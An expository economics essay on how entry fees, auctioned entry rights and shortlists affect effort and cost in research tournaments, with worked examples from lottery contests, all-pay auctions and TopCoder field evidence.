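# Entry fees and auctioned entry rights in research tournaments

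## How a research tournament works and what an entry charge can change

A research tournament is a competition in which a prize goes to the best innovation and the losers bear their own research costs. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way of finding longitude at sea, and the clockmaker John Harrison won with a mechanical chronometer. Napoleon offered 12,000 francs in 1795 for a way of preserving food, and Nicolas Appert won with canning. *Prizes and Lemons* (Ding and Wolfstetter, 2009) opens with both cases. Private firms have also run tournaments. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway offered £500 for a locomotive in 1829, and George and Robert Stephenson won with the Rocket.

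A tournament's organizer can charge for the right to compete. An entry fee is a fixed, non-refundable sum that anyone may pay to compete. An entry auction sells a fixed number of places, each a right to compete, to the bidders who offer the most under its rules. Effort means the resources a contestant spends trying to win after entering, so it excludes both kinds of payment. A contestant's total outlay is effort plus everything paid for entry.

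A contestant in a research tournament decides whether to enter and how hard to try, and an entry charge directly affects only the first decision. Once paid, the charge can't be recovered, so it gives the contestant no reason to try harder or less hard. It changes effort indirectly, by keeping some contestants out and leading those who enter to adjust to the rivals they now face.

### Why a sponsor offers a prize

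Most research sponsors would prefer an ordinary contract but face two obstacles. A sponsor cannot see how much work a researcher does, so it cannot pay for work. It can usually see how good the result is but cannot prove this to a court, so it cannot credibly promise to pay for quality either. In *Digging for Golden Carrots*, Taylor (1995) based the standard model of research tournaments on these two obstacles.

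Suppose a railway promises £1,000 for an excellent engine and £100 for a mediocre one. The railway can then save £900 by calling an excellent engine mediocre, and the inventor cannot prove otherwise. An inventor who expects this does not build the engine. A prize fixed in advance removes the reason to lie, because the railway owes somebody the same sum whatever the entries are like, and a court only has to check whether it paid. The railway also has a good reason to choose honestly because, as Giebe (2010) points out in *Innovation Contests with Entry Auction*, a worse innovation would cost the sponsor exactly as much as the best one.

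This argument assumes that the judge wants the innovation. Harrison's judges were mostly astronomers with their own agenda, and according to Ding and Wolfstetter they sabotaged his work and tried to withhold the prize money.

A prize also spares the sponsor the expense of monitoring effort. Lazear and Rosen (1981) made a similar case for pay inside firms, where an employer who finds effort costly to monitor can reward workers by rank. Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (1999), in *Acquisition Reform*, cite an estimate that regulatory oversight cost the US Department of Defense about 40 percent of its acquisition budget. They recommended that the government stop policing each firm's effort and focus on the number of competitors and the length of the contest. If they are right, controlling entry is one of the few ways a sponsor can influence a tournament.

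### Lottery contests and all-pay auctions

How much a contestant spends depends on how reliably spending wins. Economists mostly work with two cases.

In a lottery contest, each entrant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. This is also called a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study rent-seeking, which is spending on activities such as lobbying to capture a gain that already exists. In an all-pay auction, the highest effort always wins, and every contestant pays for its own effort, win or lose. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) covers both with one formula, in which a contestant's chance of winning is its effort raised to a power r, divided by the sum of all contestants' efforts, each raised to r. Setting r to 1 gives the lottery. As r grows without limit, the smallest lead becomes decisive and the contest turns into an all-pay auction.

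The lottery contest with equal contestants has a simple solution, which Duffy, Matros and Valencia (2022), in *Contests with entry fees*, derive on the way to their own results. There are n contestants and the prize is worth V to each. If one contestant spends x while each of its rivals spends y, its expected profit is

V · x / (x + (n−1)y) − x.

It should go on spending until the last pound adds exactly one pound of expected winnings, which happens when

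V · (n−1)y / (x + (n−1)y)² = 1.

Equal contestants spend the same amount, so x = y, and the condition reduces to x = V(n−1)/n². Their total spending is V(n−1)/n. Each wins with probability 1/n, so each one's expected profit is V/n − V(n−1)/n² = V/n². The table shows these values for a prize of 100, with total spending in an all-pay auction for comparison.

| Equal contestants | Effort each, lottery | Total effort, lottery | Expected profit each, lottery | Total expected effort, all-pay auction |
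|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 100 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 100 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 80.0 | 4.0 | 100 |

Adding contestants reduces each one's effort but raises total effort. If two contestants are each spending £25 and a third joins at the same level, total spending is higher, so an extra pound adds only about 89 pence to a contestant's expected winnings. All three therefore cut their spending to about £22.20. Sheremeta's review of laboratory work supports the prediction about total effort, although participants typically spend well above the level the formula predicts.

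Total effort in the lottery is always worth less than the prize. Ten equal contestants together exert effort worth 90 percent of it, and it takes a hundred to reach 99 percent. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) treats this as a puzzle in the rent-seeking literature, because near-complete waste of the prize seems to require unrealistically many contestants. Its answer is that a few contestants are enough if they move one after another rather than all at once.

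In an all-pay auction between equals, two contestants are enough to make total expected effort equal the value of the prize. Each has to bid unpredictably, because a rival could beat any predictable bid by a penny. With two contestants and a prize of 100, each picks a number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. A bid of 40 then wins 40 percent of the time, so it earns 40 on average and costs 40. Every other bid also breaks even on average. The average bid is 50, so the two together spend an average of 100. With n contestants and a prize worth V, the average bid is V/n, so total expected effort is V for any n of two or more. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries established the general result in 1996.

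The expected profit from which contestants could pay an entry charge therefore differs greatly between the two forms. In a lottery, equal contestants each expect a profit of V/n² and would pay part of it for a place. In an all-pay auction, equal contestants expect no profit, so if they all entered for certain, even a small fee would give them an expected loss.

Real contestants are seldom equal, and some weak ones give up even when entry is free. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the general solution of the lottery contest for contestants who value the prize differently. If two contestants value the prize at 100 and a third values it at 40, the third spends nothing. If the third values it at 60 instead, it competes, with a 9 percent chance of winning and an expected profit of about 0.5. It is then the marginal entrant, the weakest contestant that still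 finds it worthwhile to enter. A fee of 1 would keep it out but have little effect on the two strong contestants, who each expect a profit of more than 20. Economists call this screening, which means keeping weak contestants out with a charge that only stronger ones find worth paying.

### Research as a number of draws

A raffle can model a research tournament even when the best idea always wins. Suppose that each attempt at an innovation is an independent draw from the same distribution of ideas, and that a firm's effort is the number of draws it pays for. If all firms together make 100 draws, each draw is equally likely to be the best, so a firm that made 30 of them has a 30 percent chance of holding the best idea. A firm's chance of winning therefore equals its share of total effort.

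Giebe's algebra gives the same answer. If a single draw falls below quality y with probability G(y), the best of k draws falls below y with probability G(y) to the power k. Averaging over the possible values of a firm's best draw gives a winning chance of k divided by the total number of draws by all firms, whatever the shape of G. Fullerton and McAfee (1996), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, use the same method. With a prize P and a cost of c per draw, each of n equal firms makes (n−1)P/(n²c) draws, which is the lottery formula with effort measured in draws. Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, extended the correspondence to patent races.

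The result depends on firms choosing their number of draws in advance, but Taylor's firms draw once per period and stop when they hold something good enough. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) considers such firms when they may go on drawing for as long as they like. In equilibrium, a firm accepts a draw only if it falls in the top nc/V of the distribution. With two firms (n = 2), a prize of 100 (V) and a cost of 1 per draw (c), that is the top 2 percent, so on average each firm makes 50 draws and the pair spends 100. Firms that choose in advance would have spent 50 between them. Research with feedback and no deadline therefore uses up the whole prize, as an all-pay auction does. A limit on the number of draws lets the firms keep some profit.

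Feedback also complicates the claim that each firm does less as rivals enter, which Taylor gave as his reason why free entry is not optimal. Ozdenoren and Erkurt found a missing term in his derivation. When draws are cheap and limited in number, an extra rival makes each firm more selective, so it searches longer. An extra rival discourages effort, as Taylor described, when draws are expensive or the field is large. Field evidence does not favour simple discouragement either. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* cites empirical work in which individual firms invested more in innovation when they faced more competition. The prediction that individual effort falls is probably the least secure part of the lottery model when applied to research contests.

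### What the designer wants, and who sets the prize

Whether a smaller field is better depends on the designer's goal. The sponsor in Giebe's model wants the best innovation, after accounting for the prize it pays and the entry money it collects. Other designers want the most effort. Fullerton and McAfee's sponsor wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost. Duffy and colleagues have in mind the organisers of marathons and writing competitions, who may want revenue. The firm that sells entry in *Optimal Price of Entry into a Competition* (2021) wants to maximise profit. Someone who considers the effort wasteful or dangerous wants less of it.

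In a lottery contest with a prize of 100, an entry charge that cuts the field from five equal contestants to two lowers total effort from 80 to 50. This is bad for a designer who wants more effort and good for one who wants less. It may hardly matter to a sponsor who wants the best innovation. If a draw costs 1 and quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of 80 draws averages 98.8 and the best of 50 averages 98.0. (The lost draws would matter much more if the distribution had rare, enormous successes.) A designer who wants revenue and keeps both the efforts and the fees is indifferent as long as it can charge each contestant its full expected profit, because it then collects 100 from either field.

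A sponsor that wants research at the lowest cost can adjust the prize. To get 50 units of effort, it must offer a prize of 100 if there are two contestants, but only 62.5 if there are five. However, two contestants expect combined profits of 50, while five expect only 12.5. If the sponsor recovers those profits through entry charges, it pays a net 50 in both cases. The choice then depends on the fixed cost that each extra entrant brings and any difference in ability, which is where the argument for a small field starts.

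The sponsor could make that calculation only because it sets the prize. If a charge reduces the number of entrants from five to two and effort falls to 50, the sponsor can raise the prize from 100 to 160, bring effort back to 80, and pay for part of the increase with the entry money. Giebe treats choosing the prize and choosing the level of research as the same decision.

A regulator, by contrast, can change the terms of entry but not the prize, which is the profit the market gives to whoever has the best product. That profit is not really a fixed sum. Ozdenoren and Erkurt mention AI laboratories and drug companies as cases where earnings depend on how good the result is and more than one firm can profit, so a single prize V is a simplification there.

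Sponsors can end up in the same position unintentionally. The billiards firm Phelan & Collander advertised $10,000 for a substitute for ivory. John Wesley Hyatt developed celluloid in response, but he patented it in 1869 and never claimed the prize, because licences for film, ping-pong balls and dental plates were worth more.

For a regulator who wants to reduce spending but cannot change the prize, the effect of limiting entry depends heavily on the form of the contest. If the market works like a lottery contest with a prize of 100, cutting the field from five equal firms to two reduces total spending from 80 to 50. If it works like an all-pay auction with the same prize, total spending stays at 100 unless only one firm remains.

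## Choosing how many contestants to admit

Economists often conclude that a sponsor that controls entry should admit two contestants. Taylor argued in 1995 that free entry attracts too many firms. In 1999 Fullerton and McAfee proved that, under a condition on costs, a sponsor buys a given amount of research most cheaply by admitting two firms. Their proof assumes that the sponsor can collect money from the entrants and put it towards the prize. Without that money, a sponsor facing the same firms and offering the same prize can do better by admitting three.

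### Taylor's case against free entry

Taylor's tournament has a sponsor, identical firms and a deadline. The sponsor announces a prize and an entry fee. A firm that pays the fee may attempt the innovation once per period, at a fixed cost per attempt. It keeps its best result, cannot see its rivals' results, and may stop at any time.

The game has only one equilibrium. Every firm sets the same quality standard and stops drawing as soon as its best result reaches it. The standard stays the same in every period because whether one more draw is worth its cost depends on the firm's best result so far, regardless of how many periods remain.

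Admitting another firm gives the sponsor another set of draws, but it also reduces every other firm's chance of winning. Taylor concluded that each firm would then lower its standard and stop searching sooner. The sponsor also pays for the extra draws. Because the firms are identical, it can set the entry fee equal to each firm's expected profit, so the prize minus the fees equals what the firms spend on research. Some of that spending is wasted, since a firm may keep paying for draws after a rival has found something excellent. Taylor's best tournament balances the risk of too much research against the risk of too little, and he concluded that free entry does not achieve this balance. *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry* (2012) contains a similar result for online contests, where a small charge on every entrant does better than free entry.

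Taylor's reason fails when draws are cheap and limited in number, and Ozdenoren and Erkurt's equation shows where the effect of adding a firm reverses. Suppose the prize is 100 and each firm may make at most two draws. Going from two firms to three lowers the standard if a draw costs more than 18.75 and raises it if a draw costs less. At a cost of 25, each firm rejects 40 percent of first draws when there are two firms, but only 30 percent when there are three. At a cost of 5, the rejection rate rises from 76 percent to 81 percent. With one rival, a firm holding a mediocre result still wins fairly often. Adding a second rival makes that result much less likely to win, so when draws are cheap the firm is more willing to pay for another.

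His conclusion is better supported than his reason for it. Ozdenoren and Erkurt also asked how many firms a planner should admit if it can choose the prize as well. When firms may draw for as long as they like, the answer is two, whatever the distribution of quality. Total spending then equals the prize for any number of firms, so the number affects only how the firms search. If the prize is 100, each draw costs 1, and quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, two firms each hold out for a result in the top 2 percent, and the winning innovation averages 99.33. Three firms each settle for the top 3 percent and ten for the top 10 percent, which lowers the average to 99.25 and 99.09. Two firms do best, but the difference is so small that a sponsor with any other reason to admit more could reasonably ignore it.

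A deadline can reverse the ranking. If each firm has time for only a few draws, a larger prize cannot make two firms search more thoroughly, but admitting more firms adds draws. The extra draws matter most when quality has a heavy tail, so that the rare best results are enormously better than the typical ones. Ozdenoren and Erkurt proved that the best number of firms exceeds any given number if the tail is heavy enough. They point to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that funded several Covid-19 vaccine candidates in parallel.

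### Which firms compete when costs differ

Since Taylor's firms are identical, his sponsor only has to choose how many to admit. In Fullerton and McAfee's model some firms do research more cheaply than others, so it also matters which ones enter. Each firm chooses its amount of research in advance, which makes this a lottery contest. Assume for now that the sponsor knows every firm's costs. (When it doesn't, it can use an entry auction to find the best firms.)

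Suppose the prize is 100 and there are three firms. A unit of research costs firm A 1.0, firm B 1.2 and firm C 1.6. If only A and B compete, they do 45.5 units in total. If C then did a little research, each unit would give it about a 1 in 45.5 chance of winning, worth 100/45.5, or 2.2. This is more than C's unit cost of 1.6, so C competes. A firm with a unit cost of 2.2 or more would stay out even if entry were free.

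Once C competes, total research rises to 52.6 units and the return on a newcomer's first unit falls to 1.9, so a fourth firm would need a unit cost below 1.9. Fullerton and McAfee proved that the active firms are always those with the lowest unit costs, and that the list stops before the first firm whose unit cost exceeds the return on its first unit.

Their formulas give the rest. With a prize P and m active firms whose unit costs add up to S, total research is

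P(m−1)/S.

For three firms this is 100 × 2/3.8, or 52.6. A firm with unit cost c does a share of the research equal to

s = 1 − (m−1)c/S,

and its expected profit is P × s². The square has a simple explanation. A firm with share s wins sP on average, and at its best level of research it spends a fraction 1−s of that, which leaves s²P. Firm A does 47.4 percent of the research, so it expects to keep 0.474² × 100, or 22.4.

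| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a unit of research | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | |
| **All three compete** | | | | |
| Units of research | 24.9 | 19.4 | 8.3 | 52.6 |
| Spending | 24.9 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 61.5 |
| Expected profit | 22.4 | 13.6 | 2.5 | 38.5 |
| **Only A and B compete** | | | | |
| Units of research | 24.8 | 20.7 | | 45.5 |
| Spending | 24.8 | 24.8 | | 49.6 |
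| Expected profit | 29.8 | 20.7 | | 50.4 |

Removing C raises B's research slightly and lowers A's very slightly, because A no longer has to compete with C. The idea that a smaller field makes every firm in it try harder came from the lottery model, but even in that model it is wrong here for A, the strongest firm.

Fullerton and McAfee also include a fixed cost of taking part. If it were 3 in this example, C could not recover it and would stay out even without an entry fee. But firms decide whether to enter partly by guessing who else will, so a fixed cost can also keep out a low-cost firm when higher-cost rivals have already filled the field. Fullerton and McAfee show that when two firms enter, a firm left out can have a unit cost as low as two thirds of an entrant's, but no lower. When three enter, the limit is six sevenths. Free entry can therefore produce a field that is somewhat inefficient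 as well as crowded.

### Why two firms can be the cheapest choice

If the prize is fixed at 100, the sponsor gets less research when it drops C, the weak firm. A and B alone produce 45.5 units, at a cost to the sponsor of 2.20 each, while all three firms produce 52.6 units at 1.90 each. A sponsor that cannot charge for entry should therefore keep C.

The case for admitting two firms depends on what A and B would pay to enter. Suppose the sponsor charges every entrant the same fee, equal to the marginal entrant's expected profit. With three firms, the marginal entrant is C, so the fee is 2.5 and raises about 7.5. The sponsor pays a net 92.5 for 52.6 units, or 1.76 per unit. With two firms, the marginal entrant is B, so the fee rises to 20.7 and raises 41.3. The sponsor then pays a net 58.7 for 45.5 units, or 1.29 per unit.

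The sponsor can use the saving to make up the lost research. Research rises in proportion to the prize, so a prize of 115.8 gets 52.6 units from A and B alone, as much as before. Their fees also rise in proportion, to 23.9 each, so the net cost is 67.9, about a quarter less than before.

Most of the saving comes from leaving the firms less profit, not from cheaper research. The sponsor's net cost is what the firms spend on research plus the profit they keep after paying the fee. With three firms, these come to 1.17 and 0.59 per unit of research. With two, they come to 1.09 and 0.20. Of the total saving of 0.47 per unit, 0.08 comes from no longer using C, the expensive researcher, and 0.39 is profit that A and B would have kept if the fee had been low enough for C to enter. In this example, restricting entry is mainly a way of charging the strong firms more, whereas Giebe credits it with avoiding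 duplicated costs and strengthening incentives.

This also explains why the theorem needs a condition on costs. The condition uses the ratio of each firm's unit cost to the average unit cost of that firm and all cheaper ones. Fullerton and McAfee proved that admitting two firms is cheapest if this ratio never falls as one moves from the lowest-cost firm to the highest. In the example, the ratio is 1.09 at firm B and 1.26 at firm C, so the condition holds.

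The condition fails if B and C both have a unit cost of 1.5, because the ratio then falls from 1.2 to 1.125. A and B alone would do 40 units for a net cost of 68, or 1.70 per unit. All three would do 50 units for a net cost of 81.25, or 1.625 per unit. For a sponsor that wants 50 units, three firms are therefore cheaper than two, provided that taking part costs each firm less than about 3.75. Firm C is no worse at research than B, and its competition takes profit from A that the sponsor could not collect through a uniform fee. A field with one leader and several similar followers is not unusual, so a sponsor should check the condition before turning away the third firm.

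### Why excluding firms works differently in an all-pay auction

The calculation changes when the firm with the highest effort is certain to win. A firm that does research at half the cost behaves like one that values the prize twice as much, so differences in cost can be treated as differences in value. If three firms value the prize at 200, 100 and 60, the firm with the lowest value spends nothing even when entry is free, because it could win only by outspending two rivals who are both willing to spend more. A fee that keeps it out therefore doesn't change what any firm spends on research.

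Baye, Kovenock and de Vries showed in 1993 that a sponsor who wants contestants to spend as much as possible may do better by excluding the strongest firm. Suppose three firms value the prize at 200, 100 and 100, and one of the two weaker firms stays out. The strong firm never needs to spend more than 100, since its rival would never go higher. It picks an amount between 0 and 100 at random, with an average of 50. The weaker firm spends nothing half the time and otherwise picks in the same way, so it averages 25. Together they spend an average of 75. Both weaker firms may compete instead, but average total spending is then slightly lower. If the sponsor excludes the strong firm, the two weaker firms together spend an average of 100, the full value of the prize to either of them.

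In a lottery contest with the same three values, by contrast, excluding the strong firm reduces total spending. All three firms compete when admitted and spend 80 in total, while the other two alone spend only 50. A strong rival discourages the others less in a lottery because even a modest effort has some chance of winning.

No entry fee can exclude the favourite, who has the most to gain from competing and will pay the most for a place. Only an explicit ban can do that. As the example shows, such a ban may increase spending if the remaining contestants are evenly matched, which is a risk for anyone who wants to reduce it.

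### Whether two is still best in other models

Che and Gale (2003) also found that a sponsor should invite two firms, but their model, as Giebe notes, rules out entry fees. It also assumes that a firm can turn effort into quality with certainty. Ozdenoren and Erkurt attribute this result to the fact that each extra contestant weakens the others' incentives to try. In Che and Gale's model, the sponsor does better with an auction than with a fixed prize. Each firm offers an innovation at a price it chooses, and the sponsor takes the best combination of quality and price. When quality follows reliably from effort, two well-matched firms already compete fiercely, so a third adds little. In a lottery contest, two firms keep more of the prize, so the sponsor needs entry fees.

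Giebe's own model gives a reason to admit more contestants. All firms pay the same price per draw, but an abler firm starts with some free draws, which represent what it already knows. Able firms therefore buy fewer draws, and in equilibrium every contestant has the same total number of draws and the same chance of winning. Admitting another firm adds a fixed cost, but it also adds that firm's existing knowledge.

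Suppose five firms start with 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 free draws. Further draws cost 1 each, and taking part costs 3. The sponsor wants 50 draws in total and charges each entrant what the best excluded firm would have paid for a place. With two firms it must offer a prize of 100. The third firm would have paid 30, so the sponsor collects 60 and pays a net 40. With three firms a prize of 75 is enough. The fourth firm would have paid 12.33, so the sponsor collects 37 and pays a net 38. Admitting three firms is therefore slightly cheaper. If taking part cost 6 instead of 3, admitting two would be cheaper, at a net cost of 46 compared with 47 for three.

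Both models have a fixed cost per entrant, but they differ in what an additional firm contributes. In Fullerton and McAfee's model, it does the same research at a higher price. In Giebe's model, it brings knowledge that the sponsor would otherwise have to pay for, which he suggests thinking of as a different approach or a second opinion. Giebe's model seems to me more realistic for a hard research problem, though neither model lets two firms duplicate each other's ideas.

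### Shortlists

Many organizers choose their contestants directly. Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups, interviews about the top 7 percent of its applicants. A shortlist helps the contestants on it by leaving them fewer rivals, but hurts them by ensuring that those rivals are good. Two recent papers disagree about which effect is stronger.

*Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) supports the rule of two when the organizer cares about the best single effort. The organizer should then admit the two ablest applicants and give the whole budget to the winner. The advantage over an open contest grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of applicants. *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) concludes that every contestant tries hardest when the organizer admits everybody, whatever the prizes, the costs or the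 spread of abilities.

Both papers study contests in which the highest effort wins, contestants know their own ability but not their rivals', and those on the shortlist know only that they made it. Their conclusions cannot both be right, and a small example supports Liu and colleagues. Suppose three people apply, the organizer admits the best two, and one of those admitted has exactly average ability. Before the announcement, there was a 1/4 chance that both other applicants were stronger, a 1/2 chance that one was, and a 1/4 chance that neither was. Admission rules out the first case, so the chance that the remaining rival is stronger is 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. The formula that Sun and colleagues use for contestants' beliefs about their rivals gives 4/5.

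With the correct beliefs, the shortlist raises effort. Suppose the prize is 1, ability is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and the cost of effort is effort divided by ability. The most able possible contestant then exerts effort of 0.67 in the open contest and 0.77 on the shortlist, and expected total effort rises from 0.50 to 0.62.

An organizer that cares about total effort should usually admit more than two contestants. Liu and colleagues found that the best shortlist for this goal grows with the number of applicants, up to about 31.6 percent of a very large field. In this design, everyone on the shortlist except the last-place contestant receives the same prize, so contestants compete to avoid coming last. With 1,000 applicants, the contest could have as many as 316 places and 315 equal prizes, which is of little use to a research sponsor that needs one good innovation.

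All of this assumes that the organizer can rank the applicants by ability, and that luck plays no part once they compete. *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments* shows that when luck matters, effort rises with the number of contestants if good luck is common and falls if it is rare. When many contestants get lucky, the leaders in a large field finish close together, so a little extra effort can decide the winner. But if great luck is rare, a large field probably contains one person who has had it, and the others cannot catch up by working harder.

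### Evidence from software contests

The best field evidence comes from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 contestants in 755 of its contests between 2005 and 2007. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and the top two in each virtual room won cash. TopCoder used as few rooms as it could while keeping each to 20 people or fewer, so room size depended on the remainder after dividing the turnout by 20, which is close to random. It also assigned people to rooms at random. The economists could therefore separate the effect of extra rivals from the effect of who chose to take part.

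Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms of 17 contestants with rooms of 19. The least skilled contestants scored about the same in both. Those of middling skill did worse in the larger rooms, and the loss grew with skill up to a point, then shrank. The most skilled did better in the larger rooms, but only within a range of skill that covers about 5 percent of the observations. Boudreau and colleagues' explanation is that top contestants expect to win comfortably, so they have more to lose and work harder to stay ahead of the added rivals, while middling contestants face more close rivals for the same prizes and reduce their effort. Firm A's slight increase in research when firm C competes is a weaker form of the top contestants' response.

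A sponsor that wants the best single solution cares mostly about that top 5 percent. Boudreau and colleagues fitted a model to the data and used it to simulate rooms of different sizes. Going from 14 contestants to 25 lowered the average score, which was 271 in the data, by 41 points and raised the top score by 386. Larger rooms also mean fewer rooms, and so fewer prizes to pay. When the savings went into bigger prizes, the simulated average score rose by 113 points and the top score by 1,096. The real rooms held between 15 and 20 people, so the simulation goes beyond the data at both ends, especially the upper one.

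These results do not refute the rule of two, because every TopCoder room had far more than two contestants. TopCoder also added people at random, so any of them might have been excellent, whereas in Fullerton and McAfee's model a sponsor that moves from two firms to three adds one that it already knows is weaker. The contests do show that a sponsor should not expect its best contestants to try less hard just because the field grows from 17 to 19.

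TopCoder's organizers also split contestants into two divisions by skill, which matched strong contestants with each other without turning anyone away. In a simulation that replaced a single division with four, the most able contestants in the top division scored about 1,500 points more, and the most able in the bottom division scored up to 268 more. Contestants just above each new dividing line did worse, because they no longer had weaker contestants close behind them.

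## Setting an entry fee

A sponsor that wants two contestants may not know whom to invite, or may have no right to turn anyone away. An entry fee lets contestants decide whether to enter. Each one compares the fee with the profit it expects from competing, which depends on who else pays.

### Equal contestants

In a lottery contest with a prize V, each of n equal contestants expects a profit of V/n² when entry is free. A fee F doesn't change an entrant's best effort, so as long as F is no higher than V/n², everyone enters and puts in the same effort as they would without it. The fee only moves profit from the contestants to the organizer. With a prize of 100, the organizer can charge two contestants 25 each, or three contestants 11.1 each, without reducing effort.

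Duffy and colleagues worked out the effects of a higher fee. In their model, contestants simultaneously decide whether to pay the fee and how much to spend, without seeing who else has entered. A sole entrant wins the prize whatever it spent. If nobody enters, the organizer keeps the prize.

Suppose there are two contestants, the prize is 100 and the fee is 40. If both were certain to enter, each would expect to lose 15. If both were certain to stay out, either could enter and win 100 for little more than the fee. Neither outcome can last, so each contestant enters at random, with a probability p that makes entering and staying out equally attractive. An entrant's profit before the fee averages V if it has no rival and V/4 if it has one, so

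V(1−p) + (V/4)p = F, which gives p = (4/3)(1 − F/V).

At a fee of 40, the probability of entry, p, is 0.8. An entrant spends pV/4, or 20, which is less than the usual 25 because it may have no rival. It has a 20 percent chance of being alone, in which case it wins for certain, and otherwise it wins half the time. Its winnings therefore average 60, which just covers the effort of 20 and the fee of 40. Expected total effort is 2 × 0.8 × 20, or 32, compared with 50 when the fee is 25 or less.

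With more potential contestants, the profit before the fee is the average of V/(k+1)² over the possible values of k, the number of rivals. The table gives the results for a prize of 100.

| Fee | Two potential contestants: chance that each enters | Two: expected total effort | Three potential contestants: chance that each enters | Three: expected total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50.0 | 1.00 | 66.7 |
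| 11 | 1.00 | 50.0 | 1.00 | 66.7 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 50.0 | 0.70 | 44.8 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 32.0 | 0.50 | 27.4 |
| 70 | 0.40 | 8.0 | 0.22 | 6.4 |

In this table, three potential contestants produce less effort than two when the fee is 25 or more. Each worries more about facing rivals, and the fee leaves no profit to offset that risk.

In Duffy and colleagues' model, the organizer collects both the fees and the efforts, and its income peaks at a fee of V/n². A research sponsor pays the prize and collects only the fees, but it has no reason to charge more than V/n² either. With two contestants, a prize of 100 and a fee of 25, the sponsor collects 50 in fees and gets 50 units of effort for a net cost of 50. At a fee of 40, it pays the prize 96 percent of the time and collects 64 on average, so it gets an average of 32 units for a net cost of 32. The higher fee reduces the amount of research without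 lowering the cost per unit.

An organizer that keeps the fees while someone else pays the prize has a reason to raise the fee further. Its expected income from two contestants is highest at a fee of 50, where expected effort is only 22.2.

In an all-pay auction between two equal contestants, any entry fee reduces expected total effort. If the prize is 100 and each contestant enters with probability p, an entrant that spends nothing wins only when its rival stays out, so it expects to win 100(1−p). In equilibrium it can't do better by spending more, so this amount must equal the fee. A fee of 10 lowers each contestant's chance of entering to 0.9 and expected total effort from 100 to 81, while a fee of 40 lowers them to 0.6 and 36.

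These results assume that the organizer keeps the prize when nobody enters. Shelegia and Wilson (2022), in *Costly Participation and Default Allocations in All-Pay Contests*, point out that many organizers cannot do this. For example, a public body may renew a contract with the existing supplier unless somebody else bids. In the lottery with two contestants and a fee of 40, if the organizer tosses a coin for the prize when neither enters, a contestant who stays out may still win it. The chance that each enters then falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and expected effort falls from 32 to 8.

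Shelegia and Wilson model an all-pay auction between two contestants who know everything about each other. They find that an organizer who wants strong competition and cannot withhold the prize often does best by charging one contestant and exempting the other, even if the two are otherwise identical. The exempt contestant has a better chance of winning if it competes, so it takes part more often and tries harder. This contradicts the usual advice to handicap the stronger side.

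### When contestants can see who has entered

Random entry describes online contests reasonably well, because people rarely know who else is competing. In other tournaments, the list of entrants is public. In *Contest Design and Optimal Endogenous Entry*, Fu and Lu (2006) assume that identical contestants arrive one after another and that each knows how many have already entered. Each additional entrant lowers everyone's profit, so contestants keep entering until one more would make a loss. With a fee F, the number of entrants is the largest n for which V/n² is at least F, provided there are that many potential contestants.

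For a prize V of 100, a fee of 4 draws five entrants, 6.25 draws four, 11.1 draws three and 25 draws two. The fee has to quadruple to halve the number of entrants. If taking part also has a real cost, such as laboratory equipment, the contestant compares V/n² with the fee plus that cost. With a cost of 5, two contestants would each pay a fee of at most 20.

When potential contestants can see each other's entry decisions, any fee above 25 and up to 100 leaves a single entrant, who wins without trying. With two potential contestants and a fee of 40, hiding these decisions raises average effort from zero to 32. An organizer should not always hide the number of entrants, though. With three potential contestants and a fee of 25, a public list gives exactly two entrants and an effort of 50, compared with an expected effort of 44.8 under secrecy.

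### Unequal contestants

When contestants differ, the organizer also cares which ones the fee keeps out. The three firms in the earlier example compete for a prize of 100 and have unit research costs of 1.0 (firm A), 1.2 (firm B) and 1.6 (firm C). Fullerton and McAfee's formula gives each firm's expected profit before the fee for each set of rivals it might face.

| Firms that enter | Profit of A | Profit of B | Profit of C |
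|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 22.4 | 13.6 | 2.5 |
| A and B | 29.8 | 20.7 | |
| A and C | 37.9 | | 14.8 |
| B and C | | 32.7 | 18.4 |

A field is stable if every firm in it expects to earn at least the fee and no firm outside could expect to earn more than the fee by joining. All three firms enter if the fee is below 2.5. A and B are a stable pair at any fee between 2.5 and 20.7, because B expects to earn 20.7 and C would earn only 2.5 by joining them. Fullerton and McAfee proved that the lowest-cost firms can always form a stable field.

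A and B are not always the only stable field. Suppose the fee is 14 and firms A and C have already registered. If B joined them, it would earn 13.6, less than the 14 fee, so it stays out. C earns 14.8 against A alone, so it has no reason to leave. Any fee between 13.6 and 14.8 can have this result, even though B is a better researcher than C. The sponsor then gets 38.5 units of research, about 15 percent less than the 45.5 it would get from A and B.

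The fee allows this because it is the same for everyone. B would earn 20.7 in C's position, while C earns only 14.8, so B would pay more than C for the right to face A. But the sponsor accepts any firm that pays 14, so B cannot use its advantage to outbid C. The order in which the firms register, or what each expects the others to do, can determine which of them competes.

In this example, the mistake can happen only when it loses the sponsor fairly little research. If B's unit cost were below about 1.16, B would earn enough as a third entrant to enter at any fee C could afford. At that limit, the sponsor loses about 17 percent of the research by having C in place of B. If B's unit cost were 1.5, almost as high as C's, a much wider range of fees, from 7.2 to 14.8, could leave the wrong pair, but the sponsor would lose less than 4 percent of the research.

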